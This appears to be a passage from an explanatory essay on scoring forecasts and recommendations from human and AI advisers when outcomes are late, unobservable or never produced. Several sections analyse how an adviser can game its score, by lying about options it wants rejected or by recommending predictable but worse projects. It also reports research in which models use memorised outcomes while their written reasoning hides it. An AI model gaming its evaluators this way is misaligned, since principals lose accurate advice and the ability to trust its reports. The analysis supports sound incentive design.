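The foundation might instead use its own evidence. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, consider a principal with a noisy private signal about one of her options. The advisers forecast her signal, and she scores them against it with a strictly proper rule. Since the score doesn't depend on how the chosen project turns out, she can pay the advisers immediately and simply pick the option that looks best.

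For example, the foundation could send a nurse to inspect the vaccination project and keep her verdict ("promising" or "not promising") secret until the advisers have forecast it. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, a signal of this kind is positive two times in three for an option that would succeed and one time in three for an option that would fail. At those rates, an adviser that believes the project would succeed with probability q should forecast a "promising" verdict with probability 1/3 + q/3. An adviser that believes success is 70% likely should forecast 57%, which the foundation can convert back to 70%.

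The noise means the foundation needs many more questions to compare advisers. A ten-point lie about the project becomes a 3.3-point lie about the verdict, so the expected penalty falls from 0.01 to 0.0011. Detecting a ten-point difference between two advisers would take about 5,500 independent questions, compared with 520 when the foundation scores against outcomes, but the foundation would have each answer within days.

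The method also needs the nurse's verdict to depend on the project's prospects and on little else that the advisers can guess. If they know that new refrigerators impress her, they have an incentive to forecast her reaction to the refrigerators. A principal with no signal of her own can get one from an adviser in return for a share of her gains from the decision, but that adviser has to wait for the outcome to be paid. Alternatively, she can take signals from two advisers and reward them for agreeing, while using earlier tasks to penalize blind agreement. Both versions fail if the advisers collude. In the simulations, learning algorithms performed nearly as well as a model that had everyone's information, but the simulated signals satisfied all these assumptions by design.

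### How forecasts move

An adviser that updates its forecast every week produces evidence about itself long before the question resolves. If it expects to say 80% next week, it should say 80% now. A rational forecaster's current probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities it might give next. Write p for today's forecast and p′ for the next one. Then

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)].

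The left side is the expected squared revision, and the right side is the expected fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty that is largest at 50%. Over many revisions, the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected total fall in uncertainty. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin based a test on this identity in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021).

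Suppose the adviser starts at 70%, rises to 85% after an encouraging first report, drops to 60% when the nurses strike, and returns to 80% when the strike ends. The squared revisions are 0.0225, 0.0625 and 0.04, which total 0.125, but uncertainty has fallen only from 0.21 to 0.16, or by 0.05. The forecast has therefore moved 0.075 more than the fall in uncertainty justifies. On a single project this may be bad luck, but if the excess averages about 0.075 over many unrelated projects, the adviser is overreacting to news. An adviser that moves from 70% to 90% in ten steps of two points is underreacting. Its squared revisions total only 0.004 while its uncertainty falls by 0.12, and an observer could have predicted the later steps from the earlier ones.

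An AI adviser's forecasts may move too much simply because a language model can give different answers to the same question on the same day. If this random variation has a standard deviation of five percentage points, it adds an average of 0.005 to each squared revision, or 0.52 over two years of weekly updates. A rational forecaster that starts at 70% expects its squared revisions to total only 0.21, including the final jump to 0 or 1. The foundation could reduce the noise by averaging several answers each week.

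Passing the test proves very little, though. An adviser that says 70% every week passes, because its forecast never moves and its uncertainty never falls. An adviser that knows nothing can also pass by inventing its revisions. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to move from 70% to 80% or to 60%, the squared revision is 0.01, and p(1 − p) either falls from 0.21 to 0.16 or rises to 0.24, an average fall of 0.01, as the identity requires. The test checks only whether the forecasts are consistent with each other, and their accuracy can't be checked until the question resolves. If the true chance was 40% all along, the adviser that always said 70% makes a last revision, to 0% or 100%, with an expected square of 0.33 instead of the 0.21 it should have.

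### Other people's forecasts

A principal can also score forecasts against other forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, each forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group and scores higher the closer they come. The principal can compute the score as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question will never resolve. If you think the other group is well informed and trying hard, your best guess of its median may well be your own honest estimate.

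That stops being true when an adviser knows something the others don't. Suppose everyone has read a report that puts the drive's chance of success at 70%, and one adviser has also learned that the vaccine supplier is about to go bankrupt, so it believes the chance is 40%. The other group hasn't heard this, so its median will be about 70%, and the adviser gets the best score by saying 70% too. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, note that payment for agreement draws out only what everybody already knows. They write that tests of methods that work without outcomes, including Karger's, are few and have had mixed results.

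Their own design tries to get the private information out as well. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state a probability. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then serves as the answer. If it is r, a forecaster who moved the probability from p to q receives

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the expected improvement in logarithmic score if r is the true probability. Someone who moves the forecast from 60% to 70% earns 0.044 if the last forecast is 75% and loses 0.067 if it is 50%.

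An honest forecaster expects the last forecast to equal its own on average, because the last forecaster will have seen everything it saw and more, and it can't predict which way the extra information will move the forecast. But it has an incentive to lie, because its report influences later ones and confident agreement pays better than hesitant agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the final k forecasters a flat fee and score only those with at least k others after them. Because the later forecasters add their own information, the amount by which a lie can shift the expected final forecast shrinks exponentially as k grows. With k = 10 and a one-in-thirty chance of closing after each forecast, the market has 30 forecasters on average, and each has a 71% chance of getting a scored payment.

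The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same prior, and have evidence that is independent given the outcome. In another equilibrium, everyone repeats the same number regardless of what they know. Forecasters earn nothing that way, so the honest equilibrium is more attractive, but nothing forces them into it. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the market with real people and call such tests the most important next step.

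The independence assumption looks especially doubtful for AI advisers, which learn from much the same text. Suppose ten advisers start at 50% and each finds evidence that doubles the odds of success. If the ten pieces of evidence are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If all ten advisers have read the same article without realising it, the odds should be only 2 to 1, or 67%, but the last forecast will still be 99.9%. The principal sees an impressive consensus, and everyone who raised the forecast is paid for it, even if the article was wrong.

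*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, raises doubts about settling an ordinary prediction market on its own final price, because nothing then ties the price to the facts. It compares such a market to a bubble. It also describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices. The survey points out that this result doesn't support settling markets that way, because the traders thought they were betting on real outcomes.

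Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, finds another weakness in settling payments on a shared record. In the model, the reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as the advisers' information overlaps more, because the others' reports already determine the record. The reward holds up if the principal grades each adviser against a record that leaves out that adviser's own report. This also limits an adviser's influence over its own grade, and that influence is a larger problem when the adviser wants its advice followed. Leaving out one report doesn't correct an error that all the others share.

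### A future AI as judge

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, has proposed having a future AI grade recommendations. A person or an AI recommends a strategy today, and everyone agrees that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator will rate it on a numerical scale. Alternatively, they can agree to wait until an AI is good enough to rate it. In the meantime, forecasters predict the rating, and the principal uses their predictions.

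The judge can rate things that no simple observation settles, such as whether a ten-year health plan was sensible given what people knew at the time. The judge would also have ten more years of evidence and perhaps much better reasoning. But the rating still arrives in ten years, so the forecasters have the same weak incentives as before unless someone scores them sooner by another method.

It also requires people today to believe that a suitable judge will exist, that they will agree on which one it is, and that it will be trustworthy. Forecasters are predicting the judge's rating, so if they expect it to favour cautious plans by ten points, they should add ten points to their forecast for every cautious plan. The judge may also be descended from the systems it is judging, and Della Penna cites research in which language models used as judges favoured text that they recognised as their own.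 A principal could test a candidate judge by having it rate old strategies whose results are known, provided it has not been exposed to those results.

### Testing an AI on the past

An AI system's knowledge stops roughly at its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. Researchers can therefore ask it to forecast events that happened after that date and score its answers the same day, which they call a backtest. People can't be tested this way on recent events because they can't forget what happened. The foundation could give a new AI adviser the files on 200 closed grants, as they stood when the grants were made, and have a complete track record within a day.

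The record doesn't show forecasting skill if the answers leak into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of questions alone can leak them. For example, a backtest run in 2025 might include a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for this kind of reason. To avoid this, a backtest should use only questions whose answers would be known by the test date whichever way they turned out. The foundation should therefore leave out any grant whose two years aren't up, even if the project has already succeeded or collapsed.

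Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such dataset includes a question about whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand.

Search engines are another source of leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched for pages dated before each question opened. Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the question opened for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave away the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. One of the leaking pages was a missile database first published in 2017 that its owners updated through 2023. Another was an old article with a newer headline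 in its sidebar.

An AI model then forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no search results, 0.242 with only the clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. Almost all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks. These questions were chosen because they leaked, so the difference is larger than it would be in an average backtest. The same model also labelled the leaks and made the forecasts.

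Better filters greatly reduce leaks. Murphy combined four defences, and an audit flagged 1.5% of the search results that remained. *OracleProto* (2026) reports 137 leaks in a random sample of 10,000 filtered results, or 1.37%. But if leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster that reads 50 results per question would find at least one leak on half the questions. Leaks probably cluster on certain topics, which would leave more questions without any.

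The model's own memory is harder to filter. Developers state a cutoff date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Instructing the model to ignore later knowledge doesn't solve the problem either. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on questions that had resolved before their cutoffs. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the remaining advantage. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet their remaining advantage was 0.097 Brier points, compared with 0.067 for the other models.

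Asking a model which answers it has memorized is also unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 responds that it doesn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then selects the correct figure, $55.51. Dropping the questions a model claims it can answer would therefore leave some memorized answers in the backtest.

Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. The gap on the late-2024 questions suggests that DeepSeek-V3.2 had memorized some outcomes, but part of it may be legitimate, because later training data also contains more information about the situation shortly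 before each question resolved.

The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can mislead. They tested five leading models using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have memorised any of the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061, because their knowledge was fresher for the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of backtest data can separate fresh knowledge, skill and leaks without outside information.

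Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the score a lot. Suppose an honest forecast would be 40% and the event happened, so the Brier score would be 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, and this drop is 75% of the one perfect memory would produce. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth reduces the score by a fraction 1 − (1 − w)², so moving it 30% of the way cuts the score by about half.

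Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure how much leaked answers improve a model's score. A model's knowledge should go out of date gradually, so a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff suggests memorised answers. An auditor can also compare the model with one whose cutoff is too early for it to know any of the answers. If the model under test does 0.06 better on older questions than on newer ones, and the comparison model does 0.02 better, the estimated leak is 0.04. This assumes that, without leaks, both models' performance would change equally over time, which can be only partly tested. The methods found leaks that the researchers had planted in specially trained models, but no significant leak at the tested cutoffs in five leading models that had looked suspicious on the usual check.

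The foundation's two-year horizon makes backtesting harder. Suppose it made a grant in January 2024 that resolved in January 2026, and the adviser's training data runs to mid-2025. That data doesn't include the result, but it may include reports on the first eighteen months of the project. A clean test needs a model whose data ended before the grant, and that data is more than two years old by the time the question resolves. Backtests can remove the wait for short questions, but for long ones they mostly test models that nobody would still consult.

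### Forecasts over decades

The most direct evidence about distant outcomes comes from forecasts made long ago. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) analysed forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The study covered two things that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and the borders of countries, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but on borders they had no advantage even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as the forecast period grew longer.

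Long-range forecasting skill seems to exist in some subjects, but a principal can't assume it in others. Most of the questions are also easy because change is slow, so a low Brier score shows little unless it is lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate. The cases aren't independent either, since the Soviet collapse of 1991 produced fifteen states, and a forecaster in 1988 who was wrong about that one event could have been wrong about all their borders.

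## How can forecasts about rejected options be scored?

A rejected project never produces an outcome to score, not even a distant one. When the foundation asks about a vaccination drive and a tutoring scheme, it gets two conditional forecasts, each giving the probability that the project will succeed if funded. If it funds only one, it can check only that project's forecast.

The economist Robin Hanson faced this problem when he proposed markets to advise decisions. In *Policy Markets* (1996), he imagined assets that pay $1 if, for example, Clinton wins the next election and a war follows. Comparing the prices of such assets would show how likely traders think a war is with and without Clinton as president. He later proposed running one market for each available action, scoring the forecasts for the chosen action and voiding the rest. Hanson writes in *My Best Idea* (2026) that organisations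 have begun to try the idea only in the last few years.

Voiding forecasts about rejected options can reward lying, although it seems fair because nobody can say whether those forecasts were right. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher final forecast. Each forecaster in the market earns the quadratic reward for their own forecast minus the reward for the previous one. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance.

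If this forecaster honestly lowers solar to 1/3, the company invests in wind. The forecaster changed nothing about wind and so earns 0. But the forecaster can also claim that wind has no chance at all, and then the company invests in solar. Moving the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 earns 2/3 of a point if solar makes a loss and costs 2/3 of a point if it makes a profit, so the forecaster expects

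2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.

The forecaster loses nothing by making the false claim about wind, because the company voids it. The company ends up with the investment that its best-informed forecaster considers worse.

A single adviser scored with the ordinary Brier score faces a similar temptation. Suppose it believes the vaccination drive has a 70% chance of success and the tutoring scheme 10%. If it reports those figures, the foundation funds the drive and the adviser expects a score of 0.21. If it reports 5% for the drive instead, the foundation funds the tutoring scheme and the adviser expects a better score of 0.09, because the scheme will probably fail as the adviser forecast.

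### Why a cleverer score doesn't help

A decision rule is how the principal turns reports into a choice. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that if the principal always takes the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule can ensure that honest forecasts for all the options give the adviser a higher expected score than any other report.

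Suppose two advisers both give the drive a 70% chance, but one gives the tutoring scheme 50% and the other gives it 20%. Either honest report leads the foundation to fund the drive, so the score depends only on the report and how the drive turns out. An adviser's belief about tutoring therefore doesn't affect the expected score of either report. If one report has a better expected score, it is better for both advisers, and one of them would expect a better score by lying. If the expected scores are equal, neither adviser has a reason to prefer the truth.

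Othman and Sandholm found a score under which a single adviser does best by naming the right option and stating its true probability. The adviser can give any probabilities for the other options as long as they are lower. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) works out which scores suit other decision rules, including some that choose partly at random. If the foundation only wants to make the right choice, this may be enough. But it gets no record of the adviser's forecasts for rejected projects, and it can't trust the stated gap between the top two projects.

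Even this weaker guarantee fails in a market. Forecasters earn money by correcting the previous forecast, so each wants the company to choose the option whose forecast they can correct the most, even if that option is bad.

### Funding the second choice now and then

The remedy is to give every option some chance. Before the foundation chooses, it assigns each project a probability, and then it draws one at random. It divides the score for the funded project's forecast by the probability it gave that project. If rₐ is the probability of choosing option a, and Sₐ is the score the adviser expects for its forecast about a when the foundation checks it, then

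expected score = Σ rₐ × (Sₐ / rₐ)
= Σ Sₐ.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same total score as if the foundation had funded every project and scored every forecast. The adviser can't gain by steering the choice, and under a strictly proper rule it does best by being honest about each option. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can make honesty strictly best if and only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen.

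Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others unless those count for more. When the foundation scored one of ten template questions, all ten had the same chance of being picked, so it didn't need to divide the score by that chance. The principal can also read the forecasts before setting the probabilities and favour whichever option she likes, as long as the advisers expect her to leave every option some chance.

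Suppose the drive has a 70% chance of success and the tutoring scheme 50%. If the foundation follows the better forecast 95% of the time, its average chance of success is 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 50% = 69%. It loses one success per hundred decisions, and the rare scores for second choices are multiplied by 20. Other probabilities give the following results:

| Chance of funding the second choice | Successes lost per 100 decisions | Multiplier for the rare score | Second choices funded in 200 decisions |
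|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 100 | 2 |
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 100 |

The large multipliers are a problem when the score is paid in money. If the foundation pays $100 × (1 − Brier score), a 50% forecast earns $75, so with a multiplier of 20 the foundation pays $1,500 whenever it funds the second choice. Chen and colleagues show that the principal's maximum payment grows without limit as the smallest probability of choosing an option approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk from the market's creator to a third party.

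Insurance for the principal doesn't help a cautious adviser, though. Someone who would accept $28 in place of a 50% chance of $100 would, under the same model of risk aversion, accept about $2.60 in place of a 5% chance of $1,500. Lowering the prize to $1,400 would barely change what the chance is worth to them, so they have almost no reason to be careful about the forecast for the second choice.

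Large multipliers are less of a problem when the adviser is software that learns from average scores, though they make learning noisier. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used scores of this kind to train simulated agents that each held part of the relevant information. The agents faced a repeated choice in which they saw only the chosen option's result.

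The principal can also avoid extreme multipliers by randomising much more. In Chen and Kash's example, the principal chooses each option with probability proportional to its forecast. With forecasts of 70% and 50%, the foundation would fund the drive 58% of the time and the tutoring scheme 42% of the time. The adviser would get 1.66 points after a success and lose 0.74 after a failure, whichever project the foundation funded. But the average chance of success falls to about 62%, so the foundation loses eight successes per hundred decisions.

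### Is a small random share enough?

In theory, any positive probability of funding the second choice preserves the adviser's incentive to be honest, but a small probability produces few forecasts that can be scored. At 5%, the foundation would fund about ten second choices in 200 decisions. To detect a ten-point error in forecasts near 50%, it would need to fund about 620 second choices, which would take more than 12,000 decisions.

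Ten results are enough to catch gross dishonesty, however. An adviser might give a 5% chance of success to every project it wants rejected, and then see five succeed out of ten that the foundation funds anyway. If 5% were the true chance for each project, a result like this would occur less than once in ten thousand trials. Funding a small random share of rejected projects can therefore expose an adviser that dismisses its rivals' projects without considering them, though it is a poor way to measure modest errors in the adviser's forecasts about those projects.

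The harm from randomising also depends on how bad the alternatives are. If one treatment saves 90% of patients and another saves 20%, giving 5% of patients the worse treatment causes 3.5 more deaths per hundred patients, and no hospital should agree to that. The method also doesn't suit a decision that a principal makes only once, such as whether to close a programme for good. She would bear the full risk of a bad draw, and the adviser may reasonably doubt that she would act on the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the principal may end up with her least preferred action.

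She could randomise only between options that look close. If the drive has a 70% chance of success and the scheme 68%, choosing the scheme 5% of the time loses, on average, one success per thousand decisions. But if the adviser's own forecasts determine which options look close, it can disqualify a project by giving it a 5% chance of success, and nobody will check that forecast. The foundation can safely exclude projects only on grounds that the adviser doesn't control, such as a legal requirement or a safety rule.

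In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less harmful lottery for proposals to change something, which would randomly reject about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. It is less harmful because skipping a good change usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. This gives reliable forecasts of what happens without the change, but Hanson concedes that the forecasts of what happens with it can still be biased.

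### Records in which staff followed only some of the advice

Most principals already have a record, and no lottery produced it. They followed the advice when it seemed sensible and ignored it when it didn't. Suppose an adviser has recommended 200 projects, giving each a 70% chance of success. The foundation's staff found half of these recommendations plausible and half surprising:

| Staff's opinion | Recommendations | Followed | Successes among those followed | Success rate if staff had followed all |
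|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 100 | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Surprising | 100 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 76 | 60% |

The adviser is ten points overconfident across all 200 projects, but it appears slightly too cautious to the foundation, which sees 76 successes from the 100 projects it funded. The adviser's average Brier score is 0.186 on the funded projects and would have been 0.25 on all 200, no better than saying 50% every time. Its score on the funded projects is better because the staff screened out most of the bad recommendations. If the surprising recommendations were the good ones, the adviser would instead look worse than it is, and the record would omit the results of the advice the foundation most needed.

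Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the "selective labels problem" and used bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear or commits a crime only if a judge releases them. So when researchers test a risk score on past cases, they see results only for people whom judges considered safe enough to release.

One correction, called inverse-probability weighting, divides each result by the probability that the recommendation was followed, as the lottery does. Staff followed 90% of the plausible recommendations and 10% of the surprising ones, so each plausible success counts as 1/0.9 and each surprising one as 1/0.1. That gives 72/0.9 + 4/0.1 = 120 successes out of 200, or 60%, which is the true rate. Weighting the Brier scores in the same way gives the true score of 0.25.

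Weighting works here only under three assumptions. The foundation must know, or be able to estimate, how likely the staff were to follow each kind of recommendation. That likelihood must never be zero, because no weight can make up for a group without results. And among recommendations of the same kind, the staff's choice of which to follow must be unrelated to how the projects would have turned out.

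The third assumption is the one most likely to fail. Suppose the staff met the applicants behind the 100 surprising projects and funded the ten most impressive, of which seven succeeded. The calculation turns those seven into 70 and puts the overall success rate at 75%, even though the true rate is still 60%. Without this assumption, the original record only narrows the overall rate to between 38% and 88%, because the 100 projects that the staff rejected might all have failed or all have succeeded.

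Even when all three assumptions hold, the estimate of 60% has a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, because there are only ten surprising projects and each counts ten times. The foundation can improve the estimate by having staff write down, for each recommendation, how likely they are to follow it and why. These notes won't capture every hunch, but they are better than reconstructing the reasons two years later.

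Lakkaraju and colleagues compare an adviser's forecasts with human decisions by using the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Their method works even when decision-makers know things that aren't in the files. Suppose the foundation assigns proposals at random to two officers, 100 each, and one funds 80 while the other funds 50. The foundation can take the generous officer's 80 projects and drop the 30 that the adviser rated lowest. It knows how the remaining 50 turned out, so it can compare their success rate with that of the strict officer's 50. If the adviser's 50 did better, its forecasts were a better guide to which 30 extra proposals to reject than the strict officer's judgement. The comparison can't show whether the adviser would have spotted good projects among the 20 that the generous officer rejected, because those were never tried.

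### Trials that show the advice at random

A principal who won't leave a decision to chance may still be willing to randomise whether staff see the adviser's forecast in each case. The staff then make every decision themselves.

Suppose the foundation gets 200 proposals and tosses a coin for each to decide whether the staff see the forecast, which happens to put 100 in each group. Without the forecast, the staff fund 60 projects, of which 36 succeed. With it, they also fund 60, but 45 succeed. Nobody knows how many good projects the staff reject in either group. But because the coin split the proposals, both groups should contain about the same number of good ones, so nine more successes among the funded projects means about nine fewer good projects rejected. The staff also fund nine fewer failures. The foundation can therefore estimate how many mistakes the forecasts prevented, although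 it still can't count how many remain.

With only 100 proposals in each group, chance alone would often produce a difference of about seven successes, so a difference of nine would be encouraging but far from conclusive.

Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues use this reasoning in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024). In their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw the recommendation of a risk-assessment tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or didn't demand it from someone who went on to misbehave.

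The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The team also estimated that an algorithm deciding alone, using either the risk score or a large language model, would have done worse than the judge. That comparison is harder because randomising access to the advice doesn't show what would have happened in cases where the judge was strict but the algorithm would have been lenient. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for the differences between the algorithms and the judge.

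The trial tested one simple tool in one court, so it is weak evidence about advisers in general. A finding of no benefit can also mean that the judge ignored good advice. Such a trial measures whether decisions improve when people see the advice, which a principal usually wants to know before paying for it, but not whether the adviser's probabilities are accurate. She can learn something about their accuracy too if the adviser records a forecast in every case and she keeps the forecasts sealed in cases chosen by coin flip. The sealed forecasts can't influence which projects the staff fund, though the staff's own preferences still determine which outcomes she sees.

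### What happens if we fund it, and what happens when we fund it

Conditional forecasts have another problem, even when the adviser is honest. A forecast of what happens "if the foundation funds the drive" can refer to what would happen if the foundation went ahead for whatever reason, or to what happens in the cases where it decides to go ahead. These differ when the decision depends on something the adviser hasn't taken into account in the forecast.

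Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk only a little. ("Futarchy" is Hanson's name for government by conditional markets.)

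The foundation can create the same confusion by accident. Suppose the vaccination drive is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success, or weak, with a 30% chance, and the adviser can't tell which. After hearing the forecast, the foundation will send a nurse who can tell, and it will fund the drive only if she finds it strong. The drive would have a 60% chance of success if the foundation funded it without her check, but a 90% chance if the foundation funded it because she found it strong. If the foundation voids the forecast when the drive isn't funded, the adviser gets the best expected score by forecasting 90%. The foundation would misread that honest forecast if it took the 90% as a reason to skip the nurse, or to prefer the drive to a tutoring scheme with a reliable 75% chance of success.

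Rewording the question doesn't help if the scoring stays the same. Even if the foundation asked for the probability "if we funded it without any further checks", it would score the answer only when the nurse approved, so an answer of 90% would still earn the best score.

Real markets show the effect. Dynomight described two coins. One has a 60% chance of landing heads. The other is a trick coin that always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price, and buyers of the other get their money back. If traders will learn how the trick coin lands before the market closes, buying it early carries almost no risk, because they either win $1 or get a refund. Bolton Bailey ran this market and revealed how the trick coin lands 24 hours before the close. Until then, traders priced the trick coin far above the ordinary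 one, although they knew it was slightly less likely to land heads.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are misleading but thinks the problem is avoidable, because it arises only when somebody sets a price before the information that guides the decision arrives. By the time Bailey's market closed, its prices ranked the coins correctly. Hanson would therefore read the prices just before the decision and let people with inside information trade. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would run a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as an option.

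Dynomight replies that no payout rule can fix a market that voids its bets whenever the price is too low. Two traders who agree about every case where the project goes ahead but disagree about all the others would still expect the same payouts. This is the same argument as the earlier one about the two advisers, and it applies only if some options never get tried.

Hanson's advice is easier to follow with one adviser than with a market whose traders keep learning. The foundation can send the nurse first, give the adviser her report, ask for the forecast and decide the same day. But it also has to share anything else that might affect its decision. If a staff member later turns a project down because the applicant seemed evasive on the phone, the forecast no longer matches the cases in which the foundation goes ahead.

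Randomisation removes the remaining gap if the foundation records the probability of funding each drive. Suppose it funds a strong drive 95% of the time and a weak one 5% of the time. If it divides each drive's score by that drive's own probability, 0.95 or 0.05, strong and weak drives count equally and the best forecast is 60%. If it instead divides every score by the overall probability of funding, 50%, the best forecast is 87%, because nearly all the funded drives are strong.

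*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes a simpler scheme, in which the principal scores only decisions made by lottery. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for.) In one version, she rolls a 20-sided die. On a 20, she tosses a coin to choose between two options and scores the forecast for the chosen option. On any other number, she voids all the forecasts and does whatever she thinks best. The coin toss doesn't depend on anything about the projects, so the forecasts have to describe what each option would cause. If the options have a 70% and a 50% chance of success, the foundation loses, on average, half a success per hundred decisions.

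But only ten of the 400 forecasts from 200 decisions would get a score, and each of those ten would have to count much more to keep the incentive as strong. In a market, traders would also have to tie up money in bets that the principal will probably cancel. One commenter suggests running a thousand such markets together and announcing that all but one, chosen at random, will be void, so that traders can use the same money in all of them.

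Without a lottery, a conditional price shows a correlation that may not be causal. In 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets let people trade on each party's share of the presidential vote, conditional on who became the Republican nominee. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, argue that Republicans could have used these prices to help choose a candidate. But suppose strong candidates stay out of a race they expect Clinton to win. Bob Dole would then become the nominee mainly when any Republican would do badly, so a low price for his vote share would not be a reason to nominate someone else.

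An adviser that learns from the foundation's old files can make the same mistake. If past staff funded vaccination drives only near clinics, and 80% of these met their targets, the files support a forecast of 80% for drives the foundation funds. They contain no evidence about a drive in a district without a clinic, but the adviser may still forecast 80% for one.

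## Can the recommendation itself be scored?

A foundation that won't randomize its funding decisions can ask the adviser to recommend one project and forecast how that project will turn out, instead of forecasting every option. The foundation then follows the recommendation and scores the adviser on the result.

A recommendation is easy to score when the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Ordering supplies early for a follow-up round doesn't change whether the vaccination drive meets its target, so the foundation can work out afterwards what either recommendation would have earned. Della Penna shows that such a score favours the best recommendation, whether or not the principal follows it. But when the foundation chooses between projects, it sees only the result of the one it funds.

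### Accuracy rewards predictable projects

Suppose the foundation applies the ordinary Brier score to the adviser's forecast for whichever project the adviser recommends. The adviser believes that the vaccination drive has a 70% chance of success and knows that the tutoring scheme will fail. If it recommends the drive and honestly says 70%, it expects a loss of 0.21. If it recommends the tutoring scheme and honestly says 0%, it expects a loss of 0, so an adviser that cares only about its score will recommend the tutoring scheme.

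*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) gives a more general example, in which the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes and another action always leads to the same bad one. With ten equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast has an expected quadratic reward of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

The foundation would presumably refuse to fund a project with a 0% forecast, but the same bias can affect recommendations that look sensible. If one project has a 95% chance of reaching 500 children and another has a 60% chance of reaching 5,000, the first has an expected Brier loss of 0.0475 and the second 0.24. The adviser will recommend the first, although the second would reach about six times as many children on average. The adviser's track record will look excellent, with good calibration and a low average score, because every forecast is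 honest.

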